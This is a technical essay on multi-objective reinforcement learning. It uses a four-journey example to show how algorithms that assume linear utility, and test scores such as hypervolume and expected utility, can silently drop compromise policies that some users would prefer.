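In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) claim that a convex coverage set (CCS) always contains an optimal policy for a generalised Gini function. If so, designers could compute a CCS and use it to serve planners who value fairness.

The four timetables are a counterexample if the planner can't randomise. With a weight of 0.8 on the worse-off district, B scores 4 while A and C score 2.8, but no weighted sum of the two benefits ranks B first.

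The proof starts from a correct observation. Because the largest weight goes to the smallest benefit, the Gini score is the lowest score that any ordering of the weights would give:

| Timetable | 0.8 × north + 0.2 × south | 0.2 × north + 0.8 × south | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| B | 4.0 | 4.0 | **4.0** |
| C | 2.8 | 8.2 | 2.8 |

Siddique and colleagues then fix one ordering and note that the CCS contains a best policy for that ordering's weighted sum. Since this holds for every ordering, they conclude that the CCS also contains a best policy for the Gini function. But the best policy is A for the first ordering and C for the second, and neither does well on both. They also describe the function as a maximum of linear functions, although their formula takes a minimum. The claim would be true for a maximum, because a maximum of linear functions is quasi-convex.

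The missing assumption is that the available value vectors form a convex set. Siddique and colleagues call the optimisation problem convex because the Gini function is concave, but convexity also requires every blend of two attainable value vectors to be attainable. This holds if the planner may randomise and judges policies by their average values. By a minimax theorem, the policy with the highest Gini score is then also optimal for some single weighted sum. In the example, the fair coin between A and C gives (5.5, 5.5), which scores 5.5 under any Gini weights and ties for the highest weighted sum when both districts have equal weight.

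With randomisation, the claim is therefore true of the CCS as Siddique and colleagues define it, which includes every policy that is best for some weights. It can fail for other sets that cover linear users, such as {A, C}, which does not contain the coin. In the same paper, they argue that randomised policies can be fairer than deterministic ones, and they list as a limitation that their approach may miss concave parts of the front, where B lies.

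Their three algorithms modify Envelope, a method that learns a CCS. F-MDQ chooses actions by their Gini score. FN-MDQ adds a record of past rewards, which matters for Gini functions as for other non-linear ones, and FNS-MDQ also randomises. The test problems involved two endangered species, three resources on a grid and advertisements for seven products, with five random seeds. Each cell below gives the hypervolume, followed by the number of policies.

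| Method | Species (hypervolume in 10⁴) | Resources (10⁵) | Advertising (10⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCN | 1.81; 19.7 | 11.69; 6.0 | 10.17; 43.5 |
| GPI-LS | 2.82; 12.0 | 7.33; 43.0 | 10.44; 41.0 |
| Envelope | 2.35; 5.6 | 17.51; 19.8 | 10.55; 51.5 |
| F-MDQ | 2.22; 6.6 | 16.92; 31.3 | 10.45; 48.0 |
| FN-MDQ | 2.34; 11.7 | 20.38; 33.5 | 10.51; 52.2 |
| FNS-MDQ | 2.91; 15.4 | 24.40; 36.1 | 10.62; 51.1 |

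Siddique and colleagues report that their algorithms also had the highest Gini scores on all three tasks. The randomising version has the largest hypervolume each time, though it leads Envelope by 0.07 in advertising, with error margins of about 2 on both figures. These results support training for fairness directly, but they don't test the claim about the CCS. The Gini scores summarise all the policies each method returned, so they don't show whether the fairest available policy was among them.

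The choice of scale also matters in the resource task, where gold and gems count for 1 and stones for 0.4. A different value for stones could change which resource the algorithm treats as worst off.

### Lorenz sets for metro lines

Michailidis and colleagues applied Lorenz dominance to a larger problem, planning a metro line through Xi'an or Amsterdam. They divided each city into a grid, with 841 cells in Xi'an and 1,645 in Amsterdam, and sorted the cells into two to ten groups by house price. Each objective is the share of one group's travel demand that the line serves.

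Their algorithm, Lorenz Conditioned Networks (LCN), adapts PCN. Both train one neural network to imitate the best runs so far, given a target return for each objective. PCN prefers to store runs near the Pareto front, and LCN prefers runs near the Lorenz front. The results for Xi'an are averages over five seeds, on scales where higher is better:

| Groups | Hypervolume, PCN | Hypervolume, LCN | Sen welfare, PCN | Sen welfare, LCN |
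|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

Sen welfare is the total benefit multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. With two groups, it amounts to a generalised Gini function with a weight of ¾ on the worse-off group, so LCN should do well on it.

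The hypervolume results are more surprising, because this measure rewards covering the whole Pareto front, which LCN isn't designed to do. Michailidis and colleagues attribute them to the size of the Pareto set. With ten groups, PCN returned more than 60 policies and LCN fewer than ten, and both had only 30,000 training steps. The narrower class made the learning problem manageable, but a planner with a special duty to one group may still find none of LCN's few policies suitable.

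Because very unequal policies can be Lorenz-optimal, Michailidis and colleagues also tried steering training towards a reference point. One version finds this point by taking the largest total among the stored runs and dividing it equally between the objectives. For the bus timetables, the point would be (5.5, 5.5). B is 2.1 away from it, D is 3.5 away and A is 6.4 away, so this version ranks even the dominated D above A. It therefore assumes a stronger preference for equality than Lorenz dominance does.

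They also let planners relax the fairness requirement through a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Writing $\sigma(\mathbf{v})$ for the sorted vector, they compare policies by

$$\lambda\, \sigma(\mathbf{v}) + (1 - \lambda)\, L(\mathbf{v})$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is Lorenz dominance, and a larger $\lambda$ never removes a policy from the set. For two groups and a planner who uses a weighted sum of the sorted benefits, $\lambda$ means that the weight on the worse-off group must be more than $1 - \lambda$ times the weight on the better-off one. A new timetable that gives 6 to each district would remove A and C when $\lambda$ is at most 0.2. Above 0.2, the set keeps them for planners who value a gain to the worse-off district less than 80% as much as the same gain to the other.

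Raising $\lambda$ weakens the transfer principle but keeps impartiality. Even at $\lambda = 1$, (4, 2) removes (1, 3), because sorting (4, 2) gives (2, 4), which dominates (1, 3). The utility class still excludes the planner who favours the south, so $\lambda = 1$ does not restore the full Pareto front.

### Minimums, priorities and limited exchange rates

Other narrow classes make sense even when the objectives don't represent people, so the table again uses the journeys, scored on speed and comfort. It covers the case where the planner can't randomise.

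| What the designers assume | Journeys needed | A user who loses |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum on one objective, at any level, then as much as possible of the other | A, B, C | nobody with increasing utility |
| A minimum comfort between 2 and 4, then speed | B | 0.7 × speed + 0.3 × comfort: 7.3 → 4.0 |
| One objective strictly first, either one | A, C | speed × comfort: 16 → 10 |
| Speed strictly first | A | 0.3 × speed + 0.7 × comfort: 7.3 → 3.7 |
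| Linear, with a weight on speed between 0.6 and 0.8 | A | 0.3 × speed + 0.7 × comfort: 7.3 → 3.7 |
| Any exchange rate between ½ and 2, which may vary | A, C | speed × comfort: 16 → 10 |

The class in the first row is easy to describe but can still require a large set. A passenger who wants a minimum comfort and then the most speed takes A if her minimum is at most 1, B if it is above 1 and at most 4, and C if it is above 4 and at most 10. With two objectives, every Pareto-optimal journey is optimal for a passenger whose minimum equals that journey's comfort, because any other journey at least as comfortable is slower or has the same value vector. The designers therefore need the whole PCS unless they know roughly what the minimum is.

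They also have to decide what to offer a passenger whose minimum is 11. Perny and colleagues use this kind of search as a step in one of their algorithms, where it reports that no solution exists. A planner could instead offer the journey that comes closest, which is C.

Users with strict priorities need very few policies, because the first objective usually settles the choice. A set built for them can omit the best policy even for a linear user. If the city opened a journey worth (7, 7), a passenger with equal weights would score it at 7, against 5.5 for A and C, but nobody with a strict priority would take it. Strict priorities are also sensitive to small estimation errors. A passenger who puts speed first would prefer a journey worth (10.01, 0) to A, and a learning algorithm can easily misestimate speed by 0.01.

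Restricting the weights to a range gives a narrower class than the linear one. If the range includes weights on both sides of 0.5, the planner needs both A and C. Otherwise, one of them is enough. The planner never needs B, as with any linear class.

The last row also allows non-linear users, as long as their exchange rates stay within limits. Going from B to A, a passenger gains 6 points of speed and loses 3 of comfort, which is two points of speed for each point of comfort. If she never demands more than that, no small step along the straight line from B to A makes her worse off, even if her exchange rate changes along the way, so she likes A at least as much as B. The same argument applies to C if she never demands more than two points of comfort for a point of speed.

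Either limit alone makes B unnecessary. The passenger who multiplies speed by comfort violates both, since near A she would demand about ten points of speed to give up one of comfort. A passenger with a generalised Gini function demands $w/(1 - w)$ points of speed to give up one of comfort when comfort is her lower score. This exceeds two exactly when $w$ is above two thirds, which is also when she prefers B.

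## How training methods and test scores build in a utility class

Designers often choose a training algorithm and a score for comparing results without explicitly choosing a utility class, but both favour some users over others. The training algorithm usually assumes linear utility, which *UCB-driven Utility Function Search for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Agapitos and colleagues, 2024) calls "the highly prevalent case".

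### Optimistic Linear Support

A designer who assumes linear utility could train one policy for each of a thousand weights, but most of these runs would find the same few policies again. Optimistic Linear Support, which Diederik Roijers and others developed, picks the weights one at a time and has a test for when to stop. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy*, set out a version of it with these steps:

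1. Train one policy for each objective, with all the weight on that objective.
2. Find the corner weights, where the best policy found so far changes from one to another.
3. For each corner weight, work out the highest score that an undiscovered policy could have there. Subtracting the best score so far gives the largest possible improvement.
4. Train a policy at the corner weight with the largest possible improvement. If its value vector is new, add the policy to the set and compute the new corners.
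5. Repeat until no untried corner weight is left.

The bound in step 3 comes from a linear programme. If $V_S(\mathbf{w})$ is the best score in the current set $S$ at weights $\mathbf{w}$, the bound is

$$\bar{v}(\mathbf{w}) = \max_{\mathbf{v}} \; \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbf{w}' \cdot \mathbf{v} \leq V_S(\mathbf{w}') \;\text{ for every weight } \mathbf{w}' \text{ already tried}$$

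For the journey planner, step 1 finds A and C. They tie at a weight on speed of 0.5, where each scores 5.5. A and C are the best journeys for speed and comfort, so no journey can exceed 10 on either objective. An undiscovered journey could score at most 10 at this corner, an improvement of 4.5. The algorithm trains at this weight, finds nothing above 5.5 and returns {A, C} after three training runs.

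If the city also had a journey worth (7, 7), the third run would find it. This would create new corners at ⅓ and ⅔, where the best score so far is 7 and the bound is 8. Two more runs would find no improvement, and the search would end.

The stopping test works because the score of a fixed policy is a straight line when plotted against the weight. Between two neighbouring corners, $V_S$ follows one such line. The best score over all policies, including undiscovered ones, is the maximum of many lines, so it is convex. Subtracting $V_S$ from it between those corners leaves a convex function, which is largest at one of the two corners. So if the set cannot be improved at the corners, it cannot be improved between them. Alegre and colleagues credit the theorem for any number of objectives to Cheng (1988).

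The training runs also depend on linearity, because ordinary learning methods rely on additivity, which non-linear scoring breaks. If users scored a journey by $w \times \text{speed}^2 + (1 - w) \times \text{comfort}^2$, the stopping test would still work, since the score of a fixed journey is still a straight line in $w$, but ordinary training would no longer maximise the users' score.

If training returns policies within $\varepsilon$ of the best score, the finished set is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best at every weight. This guarantee does not cover a passenger whose utility is speed multiplied by comfort.

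### Combining policies that are already learned

Training a policy for every corner can be expensive, so Alegre and colleagues reuse the policies they have. For each policy, they store its successor features, which are the expected future totals on every objective after a given action in a given state:

$$\boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi}(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, \mathbf{r}_{t+k+1} \;\Big|\; s_t = s,\, a_t = a\Big]$$

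Multiplying this vector by a user's weights shows how good the action is for her if the agent follows $\pi$ afterwards, without any new training. Generalised policy improvement then picks the action with the best score under any of the stored policies:

$$\pi^{\text{GPI}}(s; \mathbf{w}) \in \arg\max_{a} \; \max_{\pi \in S} \; \mathbf{w} \cdot \boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi}(s, a)$$

The result can be better than every stored policy. Suppose a trip has two legs, with values written as (speed, quiet). The first leg is worth (5, 0) by the fast route and (0, 4) by the quiet one, and the second is worth (5, 1) by the fast route and (4, 5) by the quiet one. The agent has learned two policies, "fast, fast", worth (10, 1), and "quiet, quiet", worth (4, 9). For a passenger who puts a weight of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on quiet, these score 6.4 and 6.0. At the start, the best option is to go fast and then follow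 the quiet policy, which scores 7.4. The agent goes fast, makes the same comparison at the second leg and goes quiet. It ends up with (9, 5) from a combination of routes it never trained.

The combined policy is guaranteed to score at least as well as every stored policy at the weights it is given. Alegre and colleagues prove that it is optimal for every linear user if the stored policies form a convex coverage set (CCS). But picking the best stored policy is then optimal too, so combining policies can improve on that choice only while the set is incomplete. In their version of Deep Sea Treasure, combining three learned policies was enough to recover the whole CCS.

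The same guarantee rules B out, since A or C beats B at every weight.

*Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues, 2023) changed how the search picks its next weight. The optimistic bound assumes that earlier training runs found the best policy at their weights. With only 4,000 learning steps per round, the 2022 method often added inferior policies, computed misleading bounds from them and ended with a suboptimal set. The new method, GPI-LS, picks the corner weight where combining the stored policies guarantees the largest improvement. It quickly brought the largest loss for any user with a linear utility function close to zero.

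GPI-LS also deletes every policy that is not the best at any weight. If training produced B, the algorithm would remove it once the set contained A and C.

For an unfinished set, a theorem limits how much a linear user can lose:

$$q^*_{\mathbf{w}}(s, a) - q^{\text{GPI}}_{\mathbf{w}}(s, a) \;\leq\; \frac{2}{1 - \gamma}\Big(r_{\max} \min_i \lVert \mathbf{w} - \mathbf{w}_i \rVert + \delta\Big)$$

Here $q^*$ is the best possible score, $q^{\text{GPI}}$ is the score of the combined policy, $r_{\max}$ is the length of the longest reward vector, the $\mathbf{w}_i$ are the weights already trained, and $\delta$ is the largest training error. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards no longer than 1 and perfect training, a user at a distance of 0.1 from the nearest trained weight loses at most 20 points, and no policy can score more than 100. The bound is loose, but it shrinks as the trained weights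 fill the space. It does not apply to users whose preferences cannot be expressed as weights.

### One network for every weight

Another approach trains a single neural network that takes the user's weights as an input. A passenger moves a slider, and the network changes its behaviour without retraining. In 2019, Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, introduced the method called Envelope in the earlier comparisons. For each state, action and weight vector, the network estimates a vector of future totals, $\mathbf{Q}(s, a, \mathbf{w})$. After a step with reward $\mathbf{r}$ that leads to state $s'$, training moves the estimate towards

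$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\, \mathbf{Q}(s', a^*, \mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (a^*, \mathbf{w}^*) \in \arg\max_{a,\, \mathbf{w}'} \; \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}(s', a, \mathbf{w}')$$

Earlier methods searched only over actions. Envelope also searches over the other weights $\mathbf{w}'$, so if the agent discovered A while training for one passenger, it can immediately use A in the update for another.

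Yang and colleagues prove that repeating this update converges to the best score for every weight. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, at most about 0.5% of the original error remains after 50 rounds. The proof assumes exact updates for every state, action and weight, but a neural network only approximates them. The error in the proof is a difference between weighted sums, so A, C and a mixture of the two count as the same at equal weights.

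Envelope did well in Yang and colleagues' tests. In one, the agent picks a path through a tree to one of 64 fruits, each with different amounts of six nutrients. They scored the returned policies by a coverage ratio, which combines the share of returned policies that belong to the CCS with the share of the CCS that the method found. Envelope scored 0.987, and a network without the search over other weights scored 0.914. Optimistic Linear Support needed too much computation to run on this task because it has to compute corners in six dimensions.

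But the tests contained no policy like B. Every fruit was designed to be the best for some weights, and Yang and colleagues made sure the front of their Deep Sea Treasure task was convex. Their diagram of the Pareto front includes a point that no linear user would choose, and the coverage ratio counts such a point as an error. A method that returns {A, C} scores 1. If it also returns B, only two thirds of its policies belong to the CCS, and its score falls to 0.8.

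### What the test scores reward

Researchers more commonly report expected utility or hypervolume. Expected utility is the average score that users get when each picks her best policy from the set. In principle the users can have any utility functions, but in practice they usually have random linear weights. Alegre and colleagues, for instance, averaged over 100 evenly spaced weight vectors in their 2023 experiments. For {A, C}, with the weight on speed spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is

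$$\int_0^1 \max(1 + 9w,\; 10 - 9w)\, dw = 7.75$$

Adding B leaves the maximum utility loss (the loss of the worst-served linear user) at 0, because no linear user would pick B.

Hypervolume measures the size of the region that a set dominates, starting from a reference point. With (0, 0) as the reference point, A and C each dominate a rectangle of area 10. The rectangles share an area of 1, so {A, C} scores 19. B dominates a square of area 16, of which A and C already cover 7, so adding B raises the score by 9, to 28. D adds nothing because it lies inside B's square.

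| Returned set | Expected utility, linear users | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, C} | 7.75 | 19 | 1 |
| {A, B, C} | 7.75 | 28 | 0.8 |

The same journey is therefore worthless, valuable or a mistake, depending on the score.

We can rewrite hypervolume as an expected utility, so it isn't neutral, even though its formula contains no users. Suppose each passenger requires a minimum speed and a minimum comfort, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 10, and her utility is 1 if some journey meets both requirements and 0 otherwise. The journeys in {A, C} satisfy 19% of these passengers, and those in {A, B, C} satisfy 28%. These percentages are the hypervolumes divided by 100, the area of the square of possible requirements.

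The reference point sets the least demanding requirements that the hypervolume counts. Moving it from (0, 0) to (−10, −10) raises the hypervolume of {A, C} to 319 and that of {A, B, C} to 328. B still adds 9, but that is now a 3% improvement instead of 47%. With (3, 3) as the reference point, {A, C} has a hypervolume of 0 because neither journey exceeds 3 on both objectives.

A set can also have a higher hypervolume but serve linear users worse. A single journey worth (5, 5) has a hypervolume of 25, compared with 19 for {A, C}, although its expected utility for linear users is only 5. How much B adds to the hypervolume also depends on whether passengers may randomise. If they may, the mixtures of A and C together dominate an area of 59.5, which includes everything that B dominates, so B adds nothing. A researcher who scores only the listed policies implicitly assumes that passengers will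 not randomise.

### Training for one class and scoring for another

Some systems train with linear utilities but use a score that also rewards things users with linear utilities don't value. Shi and colleagues train only on weighted sums of the objectives, but choose the weights they expect to increase hypervolume the most. They divide the range of weights into sections and train one network for each. A simple statistical model predicts how much further training at each weight would improve each objective. The algorithm then favours weights with a high predicted hypervolume and gives a bonus to those where the prediction is uncertain.

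On the four journeys, B would be useful to this search because it would raise the hypervolume from 19 to 28. But successful training at any weight produces A or C, so a better choice of weights would not help. Imperfect training might produce B by accident, but to target B deliberately, the algorithm would need to specify something other than weights, such as a minimum for each objective, as IPRO does.

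Linear utility is still the usual assumption in new research. Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026) write in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* that they "primarily focus on linear operators". Their algorithm keeps a small group of policies. It scores every policy on each new run, using the current user's weights, and assigns the run to the highest-scoring policy. Each policy learns only from the runs assigned to it, so runs that suit one kind of user don't interfere with training for another.

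A lemma justifies sending each user to a single policy by showing that no mixture of policies has a higher weighted sum than its best component. The passenger who multiplies her average speed by her average comfort would do worse under this rule, because she prefers an even mixture of A and C to either journey alone.

Zhang and colleagues report both average utility and hypervolume. On a simulated hopping robot, their algorithm's hypervolume was 1.83 × 10⁷ and the best rival's was 1.61 × 10⁷, but the rival's error margin of 0.32 × 10⁷ is larger than the difference. The result on the fruit tree is clearer, since their algorithm returned 64 policies and Envelope returned 30. If every fruit is the best for some linear user, as in Yang and colleagues' version, this shows that the algorithm covers linear users well, but not how it would handle an unsupported policy.

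Zhang and colleagues made the same assumption for language models, that each user trades the qualities of an answer at fixed rates. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, to balance several of these qualities according to a vector of weights. They used two datasets, HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, and trained a group of policies, each with its own small set of extra parameters. On HelpSteer2, the group's hypervolume was 0.54 for Qwen and 0.35 for Llama, compared with 0.51 and 0.34 for a single policy. On UltraFeedback, it was 0.48 and 0.55, compared with 0.46 and 0.52. The gains are small, and the published comparison gives no error margins. The main comparison reports only hypervolume, so it does not show how well the models serve a user with a non-linear utility function, such as someone who wants an answer to be reasonably good in every respect before she cares about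 excellence in any one.

### Coverage assumed and coverage achieved

A network that accepts any preference weights as input may still perform well for only a few of them. In *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) found that hindsight relabeling, a common way to reuse training data, can cause this.

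The technique comes from tasks with a single goal. If a robot tries to reach one spot and ends up at another, the algorithm can relabel the run as a successful attempt to reach the second spot. Some researchers have applied this idea to weights. Suppose a passenger asks for a weight of 0.2 on speed, but the agent takes journey A, with values (10, 1). The algorithm divides each value by the sum of the two and records the run as if she had asked for weights of 0.91 and 0.09.

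A location that the robot reached is a valid goal, but a result may score poorly under the weights calculated from it. If the agent takes B, the algorithm relabels the run with equal weights, although A and C both score higher than B at those weights. Relabelling does more damage over many runs if the agent keeps repeating the same behaviour early in training, because nearly all its records then carry similar weights and the network gets little training on other weights.

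Bonin and colleagues tested four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks with two or three objectives, usually with 16 random seeds. Across the 36 combinations of algorithm and task, relabelling lowered the average linear utility in 19, raised it in one and made no clear difference in 16. The largest drop was about four standard deviations.

Part of the harm in the usual version comes from how the formula handles objectives that measure a penalty. These objectives are always negative, and the formula replaces negative values with zero, so the relabelled weights always leave them out. Correcting this removed the harm in one task with a walking robot, but the 19 harmful cases all remained.

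To measure coverage, they used two statistics. Effective coverage counts how many policies share the weights between them. If policy $k$ is the best in the set for a share $\rho_k$ of all weights, then

$$C = \exp\Big(-\sum_k \rho_k \ln \rho_k\Big)$$

Abandoned preference mass (APM) is the share of weights at which the user gets less than 90% of the utility that she would get without relabelling. If {A, C} is the result without relabelling, the two statistics work out as follows:

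| Set after relabelling | Effective coverage | Abandoned preference mass |
|---|---|---|
| A, C | 2 | 0% |
| A, B, C | 2 | 0% |
| A only | 1 | 47% |
| (8, 0.8), (0.8, 8) | 2 | 100% |

The last row shows why APM is needed. Both policies are still in use, so effective coverage stays at 2, even though every user has lost a fifth of her utility. Like expected utility, both statistics are unaffected by B because they count only linear users.

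In the experiments, average effective coverage fell from 2.6 to 1.9. In the harmful cases, the network still accepted every weight vector, but relabelling made its performance at least 10% worse for an average of 69% of them (the APM).

Across the 32 cases with usable data, the rank correlation with the change in utility was −0.73 for APM and 0.40 for effective coverage. The APM correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because APM and the change in utility both come from the same final policies. Bonin and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on other experiments to identify the cause. In one task, relabelling half of the records did no harm, relabelling three quarters lowered performance by about half a standard deviation, and relabelling all of them lowered it by 3.5 standard deviations. The network's errors were usually smaller on relabelled records than on the original ones,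 which is evidence against relabelling simply adding noise.

Their remedy blends the weights, with 75% from the user's request and 25% from the result. The passenger who asked for 0.2 and got A would then be recorded with a weight of 0.38 on speed. Blending repaired 16 of the 19 harmful cases and cut their APM from 69% to 6%, but it made one previously unaffected case worse. All the tasks were simulated control problems, so the figures do not show how common such a collapse is elsewhere.

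## What the choice of class decides for users in advance

Training for weighted sums leaves out B, the compromise, and omitting it does not lower a score averaged over users with linear utility functions. A passenger who opens the journey planner can choose only between A and C, and nothing on the screen shows her that a compromise exists.

### The argument

The complaint that designers have decided something on her behalf rests on three premises:

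1. A method keeps only the policies that its assumed class of users needs.
2. Users choose only among the policies that the method keeps.
3. For some users outside the class, every best policy is among those that the method drops.

If all three hold, the designers have ruled out these users' best trade-off before asking them anything. They may have dropped B without having any opinion about speed and comfort, simply by picking a popular algorithm.

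This complicates the usual argument for returning a set. Hayes and colleagues object that a single reward puts decision power "where it does not belong: with the engineers". They add that separate objectives make behaviour easier to explain. If a household robot breaks a vase, a single score may show only that swerving was worth 3.451 less, while separate scores may show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then work out whether the robot misjudged the risk or gave the vase too little weight.

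For the journeys, the benefit of a set depends on who the passenger is. Each cell gives the utility of her best available journey:

| What the designers provide | 0.7 × speed + 0.3 × comfort | 0.3 × speed + 0.7 × comfort | speed × comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, which selects A | 7.3 | 3.7 | 10 |
| {A, C} | 7.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| {A, B, C} | 7.3 | 7.3 | 16 |

Replacing the single reward with {A, C} nearly doubles the second passenger's utility but leaves the third's unchanged. It also makes the planner's choice easier to explain, but only as a choice between A and C. The third passenger can see how much less comfortable A is than C, but she cannot ask why the planner rejected B, because B is not in the set.

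Hayes and colleagues could fairly reply that {A, C} misuses their procedure, which derives the set from what designers know about the user. If the designers know only that she likes more of each, the procedure leads to {A, B, C} when policies must be deterministic. But someone, usually an engineer, has to judge what the designers know. The engineer now chooses the class instead of the weights. That choice decides less for the user, but it is harder to spot, because the class may be implicit in the choice of algorithm, whereas weights appear as numbers in the code.

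Röpke argues that designers must specify a class of decision-makers before they can offer meaningful support. They therefore have to assume something about users, but they owe users reasons for the class they choose, just as they would for the weights.

### Getting the missing policy back

Designers can recover a missing policy by retraining with a different class, but only if somebody notices that it is missing. In the traffic example from Hayes and colleagues, the reviewers discovered the pollution around a school on a map of what the learned policies did. A passenger who reviews A and C can see that both are lopsided, but not whether a better option exists. If she complains and the designers run the same algorithm for longer, they get A and C again. They have to suspect the class before they know to change it. For a one-off decision such as a course of treatment, retraining may also come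 too late.

Mixtures are a better answer. If the passenger accepts a coin toss and cares about her average over many trips, {A, C} gives her something better than B, and the third premise fails. But designers who rely on this are making two more assumptions about her without asking her.

### When a narrow class is reasonable

Leaving out a user's best policy may lower her utility only slightly. Hayes and colleagues accept that in some domains the loss from forcing non-linear preferences into a single reward may not matter much, though they worry about domains with ethical stakes. The passenger who adds square roots loses nothing without B, while the one who multiplies loses 37.5%. The loss is zero by construction for every user in the designers' chosen class, so designers have to consider some users outside the class before they can call it small.

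Designers may also choose a narrow class because they know enough about the user's utility to justify it. A company that will sell everything it produces at market prices, for example, has linear utility, so it has no use for policies that only a user with non-linear utility would want. Hayes and colleagues criticise always computing the Pareto front partly because this can use computation on policies of very little use to the actual user. Their objection applies when designers have such knowledge, but it doesn't justify assuming linear utility because the software requires it.

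The most serious objection is that a long list can keep a user from finding her best policy, just as a short one can. On Röpke's largest random problems, the distributional undominated set had 639 policies on average. A user who reads 20 of them at random has about a 3% chance of seeing her best one, so a list of 20 that contains it half the time would serve her far better.

But this argument is about which policies to show, and the designers can store more than they show. A planner can keep all 639 policies and use a few questions to decide which ones to show the user. If the answers point to an unusual preference, a policy that suits it is still available, though whether this works depends on the questions.

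### How preference questions can hide the error

Suppose the planner stores only A and C, and assumes the passenger puts a weight $w$ on speed and $1 - w$ on comfort. It asks which journey she prefers. If she multiplies speed by comfort, both are worth 10 to her, so she says she has no preference. The planner then solves $1 + 9w = 10 - 9w$ and gets $w = 0.5$. Her answer fits the model perfectly, and more questions about the same two journeys will only confirm this weight.

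An offer of B exposes the mistake. With $w = 0.5$, the model predicts that she will prefer A, by 5.5 to 4, and she picks B. No other weight can rescue the model once she has compared B with both alternatives:

- preferring B to A requires $4 > 1 + 9w$, so $w < \tfrac{1}{3}$;
- preferring B to C requires $4 > 10 - 9w$, so $w > \tfrac{2}{3}$.

The problem also arises without ties and in lists of more than two policies. Each policy in the smallest convex coverage set (CCS) is the only best choice at some weights. Any favourite a user picks from this set is therefore consistent with a weighted sum, even if her real utility is nothing like one. Fuller rankings of a longer list can sometimes reveal that her utility is non-linear, but a model that allows for careless answers may treat this evidence as noise.

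A planner that selects its questions strategically would not ask about B either. A typical strategy is to ask about policies that might turn out to be best, and under a linear model B never can be. After a year, the usage data show some passengers taking A, others taking C and nobody taking B, which the designers could easily read as further proof that nobody wants a compromise.

### Asking without assuming linearity

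A planner can also learn preferences while assuming only that more is better. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, modelled the user's utility with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of uncertainty for every value vector. The user repeatedly compares two options. After each comparison, the model updates and the program picks a new option with a good chance of beating the best so far.

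They built in the assumption that more is better in two ways. They started from a rough guess that utility is an equally weighted sum of the objectives, which the user's answers could then override. They also added comparisons that the user never sees. The program records every option as worse than an imaginary one with the best value on each objective, and better than an imaginary one with the worst value on each. For the journeys, these imaginary options would be (10, 10) and (1, 1).

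To test this, they simulated users with five objectives and utility functions of the form

$$u(\mathbf{v}) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\, f_i(v_i)$$

where each $f_i$ is an increasing curve, either a series of smooth steps or a cubic. Over 100 runs for each kind of question, the linear guess helped a great deal at first. If the program kept it throughout, though, users eventually ended up worse off than if it had started with no guess at all. Dropping the guess after five questions and keeping the hidden comparisons worked best. A linear assumption can therefore be a good way to start a conversation with a non-linear user and a bad way to finish it.

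Zintgraf and colleagues also compared ways of asking users about their preferences. Simulated users reached higher utility when they ranked all the options they had seen than when they only compared the best option so far with a new one. Fifty people recruited online reached similar utility with both methods, though most liked ranking best. They chose among job offers that differed in salary, probation period and days of working from home. Each followed a written description of somebody's preferences, so the researchers knew the correct utilities. In the one minute allowed for each method, they answered about 15 pairwise questions or 8 to 10 ranking questions.

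In the last test, which used real preferences, two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam looked for the best signal settings for a busy area, judged on 11 measures of delay and queue length. The researchers had simulated 256 settings and removed the Pareto-dominated ones, leaving 75. With ranking, the experts were satisfied after 8 and 12 queries, and both settled on the same setting. With pairwise comparisons, they needed 22 and 20 queries and settled on different settings. The experts' true utilities are unknown, so the trial cannot show that either found their best option. But it suggests that a person can work with a list of 75 without reading all of it, which weakens the case for shortening lists in advance.

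Every simulated user added up separate scores for the objectives, so the simulations are little evidence about users who judge a journey by the worse of its two scores. Zintgraf and colleagues also have the program ask only about options in the computed set, to avoid biasing users or raising false hopes with options that don't exist. But B does exist, and if an earlier step has removed it, the program will never ask about it, however flexible its model of utility. In their theory, users can choose among mixtures of CCS policies, which solves the problem only for people who accept mixtures and care about averages.

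Flexible models have a drawback too. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) warns that a Gaussian process restricted only to be increasing may need more answers from users than a formula with a few adjustable parameters. Designers who can ask only a few questions could fit the simple formula and reserve one or two questions about a policy like B for checking it.

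### Learning a large set and pruning later

Röpke's advice is to "learn large, prune later", which means training a broad set first and then cutting it down to suit a particular user without retraining. The reason for this order is that a planner with {A, B, C} can delete B once a passenger's utility is known to be linear, but a planner with only {A, C} needs more training to find B.

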